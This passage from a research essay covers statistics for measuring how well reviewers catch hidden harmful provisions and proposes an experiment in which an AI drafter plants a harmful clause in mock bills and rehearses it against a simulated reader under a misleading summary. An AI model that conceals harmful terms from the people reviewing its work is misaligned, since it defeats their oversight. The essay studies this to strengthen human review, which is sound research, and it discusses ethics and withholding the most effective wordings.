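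Verma provides a real example. His hardest errors kept the right case but changed the page number, so the cited page would usually not support the claim. The table gives three AI models' results for citations in court opinions. The last two columns are calculated from his figures, and the last one assumes that 1 per cent of citations are faulty.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Share of warnings that would be right |
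|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.66 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 1.33 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.39 | 8% |

Of the 14 model configurations Verma tested, GPT-4o had the highest detection rate and Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest. But measured by d′, Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice as good as GPT-4o at telling faulty citations from sound ones. Verma's labels were imperfect, because a citation whose page has been changed sometimes still supports the claim. Legal analysts who did not know which citations Verma had altered agreed with his labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

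When hidden provisions are rare, most warnings can be wrong even with a respectable d′. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bills contain one. The first panel flags 70 of these and 2,970 of the 9,900 clean bills, so only 70 of its 3,040 warnings, about 2.3 per cent, are right. The second panel uses a stricter threshold and is right in just over 5 per cent of its warnings, but it misses 72 of the 100 bills with hidden provisions. For half the warnings to be right at a 70 per cent detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.7 per cent, which requires a d′ of about 3. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the detection rate might be lower than 70 per cent.

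These calculations count whole bills. When reviewers mark individual clauses, testers should calculate both the detection rate and the false alarm rate per clause, because a d′ that combines a per-clause detection rate with a per-bill false alarm rate is meaningless.

### The right clause for the wrong reason

A resident might flag the definition of "emergency" because "contamination" is too vague. She has found the right clause but missed the renewable certificates. If the panel can only accept or reject the bill, her vote against it counts the same as any other. But if the drafter then defines contamination precisely, she may be satisfied and approve a bill in which the trick still works.

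Ebadian and colleagues developed a scale for such cases. An AI judge read the explanations that models gave when they had chosen the original in only one of the two orders. The judge graded an explanation "exact" only if it identified the changed element, how it had changed, and why the change was a flaw. The other grades were for identifying the right element but giving a different reason, identifying a different but valid flaw, and finding no flaw. Of 8,781 explanations, 85.5 per cent were exact and 14.4 per cent identified the right element but gave a different reason.

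None identified a different valid flaw, probably because the models could compare two nearly identical texts. Residents reading a single 40-page bill would raise many other objections. The grading was also partly subjective. When a second AI model regraded 80 explanations that the first had not graded as exact, it disagreed on 23.

Suppose that, of 100 residents, 30 explain the renewal trick, 25 flag the definition for another reason, and 45 do not flag it. The detection rate is 30 per cent if only exact answers count, 55 per cent if any flag on the clause counts, and 42.5 per cent if a wrong reason earns half credit. Half credit is arbitrary, so it is better to publish the first two counts than only the 42.5 per cent. Testers should also measure how many residents flag an ordinary definition in the clean bill. If 25 per cent do, the flags for other reasons may just reflect a general dislike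 of definitions.

### Weighting by severity

A simple count gives every planted provision equal weight. Suppose the water bill contains three, and the testers give them harm scores of 10 for the renewable powers, 3 for a clause that allows the sale of data on households' water use, and 1 for a delay in publishing accounts. One resident catches the two lesser provisions and another catches only the renewable powers. By count, the first resident scores 67 per cent and the second 33 per cent. If the provisions are weighted by harm, the first scores 4 out of 14, or 29 per cent, and the second 71 per cent.

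People with different values can disagree about the weights, just as they can about the key. Someone who cares a lot about privacy might also give the data clause a 10. The first resident would then score 11 out of 21, or 52 per cent, and the second 48 per cent, which reverses their order again. Testers should fix the weights before they see any results, and check whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion. A coarser scale may cause fewer arguments. *CLAUDETTE* (2018), a project to detect unfair terms in online contracts, uses three labels, for example: clearly fair, potentially unfair and clearly unfair.

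The severity of a hidden clause is different from the difficulty of finding it. The models in Verma's test caught at least 93 per cent of citations to an entirely wrong case but far fewer citations to a wrong page, although either error can leave a legal argument without support. The score measures protection if testers give extra weight to harmful clauses, but skilful reading if they give it to hard-to-find ones.

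### Real problems that nobody planted

Reviewers also find defects that are not in the key. Suppose residents flag 30 of 100 supposedly clean bills, and a lawyer confirms that 12 of those flags point to real problems. Those 12 bills were not clean, so the false alarm rate is 18 out of 88, or about 20 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. With a 70 per cent detection rate, d′ rises from 1.05 to about 1.35.

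If the lawyer checks only the flagged bills, this correction overstates how well the residents did, because it removes false alarms without revealing the defects they missed. The lawyer should also check a sample of the bills that nobody flagged. She should not know which reviewer raised each flag, or whether it came from a person or an AI system, since that could influence her judgement.

Even then, there will be some defects that nobody finds. The overlap between two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many, and the same method would work for two teams searching the same law for surprising provisions. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers adopted it for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. If two inspectors find n₁ and n₂ defects, and m are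 on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

The formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a bill has 12 easy defects and 12 hard ones, and that each of two lawyers has an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy defect and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each lawyer finds 10.8 defects, with 7.8 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 15. The lawyers have found about 14 between them, so they would conclude that about one is left, when there are about ten.

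In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared several such estimates using data from real inspections of software requirements. They found that the estimates tended to be too low, and that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend the jackknife, an estimate that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of defects that only one of k inspectors found by (k − 1)/k, and adds the result to the total number found. If five lawyers find 16 defects, including five that were noticed by only one lawyer each, the estimate is 16 + 5 × 4/5, or 20.

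Another method estimates the probability that the next sighting will be of a new defect. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of defects seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If residents make 40 valid flags and six of them each concern a defect that nobody else raised, the estimate is 6/40, or 15 per cent. In simulations with 25 sightings, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true value 27.7 per cent, a slight overestimate, which is safer than an underestimate.

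None of these methods can rule out a well-hidden provision. A clause disguised so well that no reviewer would flag it appears on nobody's list and adds nothing to either kind of estimate. The methods are therefore more useful for accidental defects than for the work of a capable drafter. Testers know how many provisions were planted, so they can apply the same formula to those provisions to measure how far the estimates fall short.

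### Dropping, weighting or separating disputed clauses

Suppose testers plant 100 clauses, one per bill. Independent judges agree that 80 are harmful but split evenly over the other 20. Reviewers flag 64 of the agreed clauses and 6 of the disputed ones, and they also flag 30 per cent of clean bills.

| Treatment of the 20 disputed clauses | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 70% | 1.05 |
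| Give them half weight | 74% | 1.18 |
| Drop them | 80% | 1.37 |
| Report them apart | 80% agreed, 30% disputed | 1.37 agreed, 0 disputed |

Dropping disputed clauses gives the cleanest answer key, but it may remove the most useful cases. A drafter who wants an excuse ready will choose a clause that some people would defend. Judges may also call a clause disputed because they have not understood how it does harm, so the best-disguised clauses would tend to be left out of the results.

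In *Tampered ML*, reviewers rated 66 per cent of the flaws valid in pairs that three leading AI models all failed, and 93 per cent in pairs that all three solved. At the reviewers' validity rates, dropping every flaw not rated valid would raise the share of pairs that all three models solved from 52 to about 56 per cent. Some of that increase is a fair correction, because a model should not lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong answer key. The rest may come from removing real flaws that the reviewers also failed to recognise.

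Weighting each clause by the share of judges who consider it harmful keeps every clause in the score and accounts for the judges' doubts. However, a single score doesn't show which clauses reviewers missed. The weights are also unreliable with few judges. In a group of five, one lawyer changing her mind moves a clause's weight by 20 percentage points.

Reporting the disputed clauses separately is the most informative choice because it shows that these reviewers flagged them no more often than clean bills, a result the other three treatments obscure. The main drawback is low precision. With only 20 disputed clauses, a measured rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) is a precedent for keeping difficult cases. It retained three categories of legal argument with low annotator agreement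 and published the agreement figures.

Testers can also avoid part of the dispute by first scoring reviewers on facts. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of AI services, annotators recorded what the terms stated and avoided subjective interpretation. The follow-up question about whether the water bill let the administrator keep her powers for a year without a board vote has a correct answer, whatever residents or judges think of emergency powers.

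## A worked design for a ratification experiment

Researchers could use existing methods to run the missing experiment, in which people vote on bills containing provisions hidden by an AI system. The design below is an untested proposal, and other researchers could reasonably choose different numbers.

The experiment's main purpose is to measure how much worse human reviewers are at catching hidden provisions when the drafter has rehearsed. Dogra and colleagues tested this only on AI critics.

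### Three versions of each bill

An AI system first writes an honest 40-page bill for an imaginary town. It then follows instructions to plant and hide a harmful provision, which it rewrites ten times against a simulated reader. The testers keep three versions of the bill: the honest one, one with the first draft of the provision, and one with the rehearsed draft. In the water bill, the honest version would define "emergency" as a drought, a contamination or a failure of supply. The first draft might add "or any period that the administrator certifies as an emergency", and the rehearsed draft might use the wording about events that may recur.

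The three versions of the bill differ only in the provision, and all carry the same summary from the drafter. That summary, "Time-limited emergency powers, with a board vote on any extension", is accurate for the clean bill but misleading for the other two. Two lawyers who have not seen the drafter's instructions confirm that rehearsal has not weakened the provision. Testers also need to check that the AI system is really trying to hide the provision.

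The experiment uses 30 such bills on five subjects, including water, housing and parks. Each subject has two bills for each of three tricks: a misleading definition, a pair of clauses that do harm only together, and leaving out a duty that was in the old law.

Each bill goes to four panels of twelve residents, recruited by random invitation, like jurors. Two panels get the clean version, one gets the first draft and one gets the rehearsed draft. That makes 120 panels and 1,440 people. Giving half the panels a doctored bill will probably inflate the detection rates, but if only one panel in 50 got one, the study would need 3,000 panels for 60 to review a doctored bill.

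### A three-hour session

| Stage | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 10 | Residents learn how the vote and the payments work. They also learn that some bills in the study are worded so that part of their effect is easy to miss, and others are not. |
| Reading | 90 | Each resident reads the bill and its summary on a tablet that records which pages they open. The old law is there to consult. |
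| Private notes | 10 | Each resident writes down any provision that worries them and what it would do. |
| Discussion | 30 | The chair reads out every note, and the panel discusses the bill. |
| Vote | 5 | Residents vote in secret. Seven votes pass the bill. |
| Questions | 20 | Residents explain their votes and answer questions about the bill. |
| Explanation | 15 | Testers explain the provision, and residents vote again. |

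Even slow readers should finish the bill with about 20 minutes left to compare passages. Everyone stays for the full 90 minutes, so nobody can leave early by skimming. Residents also earn a dollar for each of ten factual questions they answer correctly, and the questions can come from any page.

Residents also know that a $20 bonus will rise or fall according to how the town would fare under their decision. The experimenters withhold the exact formula because it would draw attention to the emergency powers. In the water bill, the repairs and other benefits add $10 to each resident's bonus, and every 90-day period of emergency powers subtracts $3. The clean bill leads to one such period, and each doctored bill leads to six.

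| Panel's decision | Bonus with a clean bill | Bonus with a doctored bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $27 | $12 |
| Reject | $20 | $20 |

A panel that approved every bill without reading it would earn $19.50 on average, so blanket approval and blanket rejection pay about the same. The clause must also cost residents more than the rest of the bill is worth to them, or informed residents would have no financial reason to reject the bill.

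The payments define the clause as harmful, but some residents might sincerely prefer longer emergency powers. The main measure is therefore whether a resident understands the provision, regardless of how she votes. She has detected it if her private note identifies it and explains what it does. Testers also report how many residents flag the provision for any reason, and how many flag the same passage in the clean bill. They collect the notes before the discussion, because one perceptive resident could tell the other eleven the answer during it.

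The questions after the vote go from general to specific, so that the specific ones don't give away answers to the general ones. Residents first say why they voted as they did. They then answer the factual questions, including whether the administrator could keep her powers for a year without a board vote. They also answer one about a slightly odd but harmless clause, to check that they read that page. Finally, they say whether they would have kept the emergency provision if they could have voted on it separately. Panels with a clean bill answer the same questions and later hear an explanation of the bill's ordinary definition.

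### What the design leaves out

Paying residents an assumed average of $75 each would cost $108,000, not counting fees for lawyers or rooms. Each extra version of the bills would add 30 panels, or 360 people, and $27,000 in payments, so a first study should have few conditions.

The design has no group that learns about the provision before voting, which the full four-arm comparison would require. The second vote is a cheaper substitute, but a weaker one because some residents will stick to their first answer to appear consistent. The design also gives every panel the drafter's summary and leaves testing different summaries to a later study.

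Residents have no AI assistant, and the tablets are offline. An assistant might well help them, but assistants change so quickly that results obtained with one could soon be out of date. A measurement of unaided readers would stay useful for longer, and later studies of assistants will need it for comparison. The study also doesn't use human lawyers to plant provisions, so it can show whether rehearsal helps an AI drafter but not whether that drafter is better than a professional.

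### Bills are a sample too

Writing one bill and giving it to 500 people would be much cheaper. The results would show fairly precisely how often people catch the trick in that bill, but little about other bills, which might be much easier or harder. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, criticise experiments that make this mistake with photographs, words and other materials. Researchers routinely treat their participants as a sample of the people they might have tested, but seldom do the same with their materials, which can make a result look much more certain than it is.

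Using a single bill also makes it harder to tell why detection fell. The rehearsed definition might be harder to spot because of the rehearsal, or because this rewrite happened to move a telling word to the end of a long sentence. Wells and Windschitl warn in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that failing to sample materials can cast doubt on what an experiment measured, as well as how widely its result applies.

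Adding participants cannot make up for too few bills. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that if the number of documents is fixed, adding participants raises a study's statistical power (its probability of detecting an effect that exists) only up to a limit. They cite a survey of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge.

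### How many readers and how many bills

Suppose rehearsal lowers the detection rate from 50 to 35 per cent. If every reader had a different bill, so that all the observations were independent, the number of readers needed in each condition would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With 0.50 and 0.35, the formula gives 167 readers in each condition.

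Twelve people who read the same bill provide less information than twelve who read different ones, because they all tend to miss the same obscure clause. To allow for this, testers multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readers per bill and ρ measures how similar their results are. Sharing a bill makes no difference when ρ is 0, and all readers of a bill get the same result when ρ is 1.

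Nobody has measured ρ for hidden provisions, so the proposal assumes 0.1. If the average detection rate is 50 per cent, the rates for individual bills then typically differ from it by about 16 points. With twelve readers per bill, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1, which raises the number of readers from 167 to 351. Rounding up to whole panels gives 30 bills and 360 readers in each condition.

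| Readers per bill | Bills needed | Readers needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 6 | 42 | 252 |
| 12 | 30 | 360 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 19 | 1,900 |

With this ρ, the study needs at least 17 bills, no matter how many people read each one. The 500 readers of a single bill would provide about as much information about bills in general as ten independent readers (500/50.9).

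The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions. With twelve readers per bill, the study would need 22 bills if ρ were 0.05 and 45 if it were 0.2. It would also need more readers if detection rates were low, since a fall from 10 to 5 per cent requires 432 independent readers in each condition instead of 167. A pilot should therefore come first, although a handful of bills will give only a rough estimate of ρ.

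The figure of 30 is cautious in one respect, because the calculation treats the bills in the two conditions as unrelated. Here the same bills appear in both, so a bill that is hard in every version does not distort the comparison. Judd and colleagues recommend reusing materials across conditions where possible, and note that this does not make participants suspicious, as showing the same people several conditions can. Each resident therefore reads only one bill.

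Some psychologists think far fewer documents would be enough. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten can often be more than enough if researchers choose them carefully and check whether they all give similar results. He re-examined a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret. The average over 20 scenarios showed a clear effect, but nearly half of them did not show it individually. If rehearsal made every provision harder to find by about the same amount, ten bills might be enough here too. Nobody knows whether it does, which is a good reason to start with 30 and publish the detection rate for each. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind Simonsohn's argument, also recommends choosing materials by a documented, repeatable procedure, which the grid of subjects and tricks is meant to provide.

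The study will be much less informative about how panels vote. Each planted version has only 30 panels, so the study could easily miss a difference of less than about 35 percentage points in how often panels reject the bill.

### Fixing the key and the analysis in advance

Before the first session, testers should register the final text of all the bills, the answer key, the rules for excluding participants, the main comparison and the statistical model. Otherwise, they could make the results look better after seeing them, for example by dropping a bill because they now consider its clause unfair, or by starting to count vague complaints as detections. The statistical model should treat both residents and bills as samples.

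The answer key has to stay secret until the last session. Testers can register a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single word, and release the file later. The Open Science Framework, which many researchers use to store files, will stop accepting new ones in November 2026, according to *OSF Will Stop Accepting Your Research Files, You Can Use ResearchBox Instead* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026). It will still accept registered plans, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, so testers can register the fingerprint there and store the file elsewhere.

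The people who write the provisions should not score the residents' notes, because they know what they meant and may read that meaning into a vague remark. Two scorers should read each note separately, without knowing whether the provision was a first or a rehearsed draft, and a third should settle disagreements. Scorers will often know whether a bill was doctored, because a note may quote the clause. The staff who run the sessions should not know which version a panel has, and should read from a script.

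### The "hypocrite commits" affair

The towns in the proposed experiment are imaginary, and the residents have agreed to take part. A test on a real legislature would be more realistic, but a similar test on Linux developers in 2020 went badly wrong.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Maintainers, who are volunteers and company employees, review proposed changes to the kernel, called patches. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) describe finding three places in the code where a flaw needed only one more condition to become dangerous. They wrote three patches of under five lines, each of which fixed a minor bug nearby but also supplied the missing condition. They then emailed the patches to the maintainers without revealing the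 experiment.

Wu and Lu planned to step in as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, point out the flaw and send a correct version. They say that no flawed patch entered the kernel. They did not seek approval from the university's ethics board beforehand, because they thought they were studying a process and not people. The board considered the study only after critics objected to it online, and decided that it was not research on human subjects.

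A leading computer security conference had accepted their paper with very positive reviews. One reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. In April 2021, patches from another project by the same group revived the dispute, and a senior Linux developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the whole university from contributing. Linux developers then had to recheck 435 earlier contributions associated with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. They found 349 correct and 39 still in need of repair. In a message quoted in Cook's (2021) *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, the university team told the developers that its earlier patches had been honest attempts to fix bugs. The team also apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

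Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the conference's programme committee could vote on retracting it. In its statement (IEEE S&P, 2021), the committee criticised the deception, the failure to debrief the maintainers and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It also found that the ethics board had received too little detail about the experiment, and admitted that it should not have let the researchers seek clearance after running it.

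The study was also a poor test of detection. The committee confirmed that the maintainers had accepted none of the three flawed patches, but for various reasons not necessarily related to the flaws. It found parts of the paper's description misleading and its main claims unproven. It concluded that an experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as valuable scientifically and much less likely to do harm.

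### Realism and consent

The residents in the proposed experiment know that someone may be trying to fool them, so they will probably read more carefully than a panel in ordinary service, though it is hard to say by how much.

Planting a clause in a live bill would be worse than Wu and Lu's experiment on Linux. They could stop a patch by email, but a researcher might have no way to stop a bill once it reached the floor. The public would then have to live under the clause without having had a chance to consent. Legislators might also have to recheck everything else from the same drafting office. The added realism doesn't justify these risks, so researchers should plant nothing in a bill that could become law.

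A legislature could still agree to a test with mock bills. One reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) compared the Linux patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to their own staff. Another replied that senior managers authorise those emails and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. Members and staff could similarly agree at the start of a year to receive a few mock bills, with an independent person able to stop the test. The bills would arrive at unannounced times to preserve some of the surprise.

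This consent is less free than it looks, because a junior lawyer may not feel able to refuse once the leadership has agreed. Researchers should let individuals opt out privately and should never reveal to employers or reporters which reviewers missed a clause. They should also address the maintainers' complaint about wasted time in a practical way, for example by paying for the hours staff spend on the mock bills.

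The residents in the proposed experiment need protection too. Before they agree to take part, they should know that some documents may mislead them and that they will get a full explanation at the end. After hearing it, they should be able to withdraw their answers. An ethics board has to approve all this before the first session.

### Publishing results without a manual for drafters

The results could help dishonest drafters as well as reviewers. A complete archive would contain 30 hidden provisions ranked by how few people noticed them, along with the instructions that produced them. Published bills could also end up in the training data of later AI models, which would spoil the bills for future tests.

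But withholding everything would be a mistake, because other researchers could not check whether the provisions were harmful or cleverly hidden, and reviewers could not practise on them. Dishonest drafters also know the general tricks already.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the protocol, the clean bills, the scoring rules and the detection rate for each bill, identified only by code number, but to withhold the rehearsal instructions and the wording that fooled the most people. Researchers with a good reason could read the withheld material under an agreement, and independent lawyers could publicly confirm that the provisions had the effects listed in the answer key. The wording that fooled the most people should go first to legislative drafting offices, which can search real bills for it, and be published once someone has found a check that catches it.
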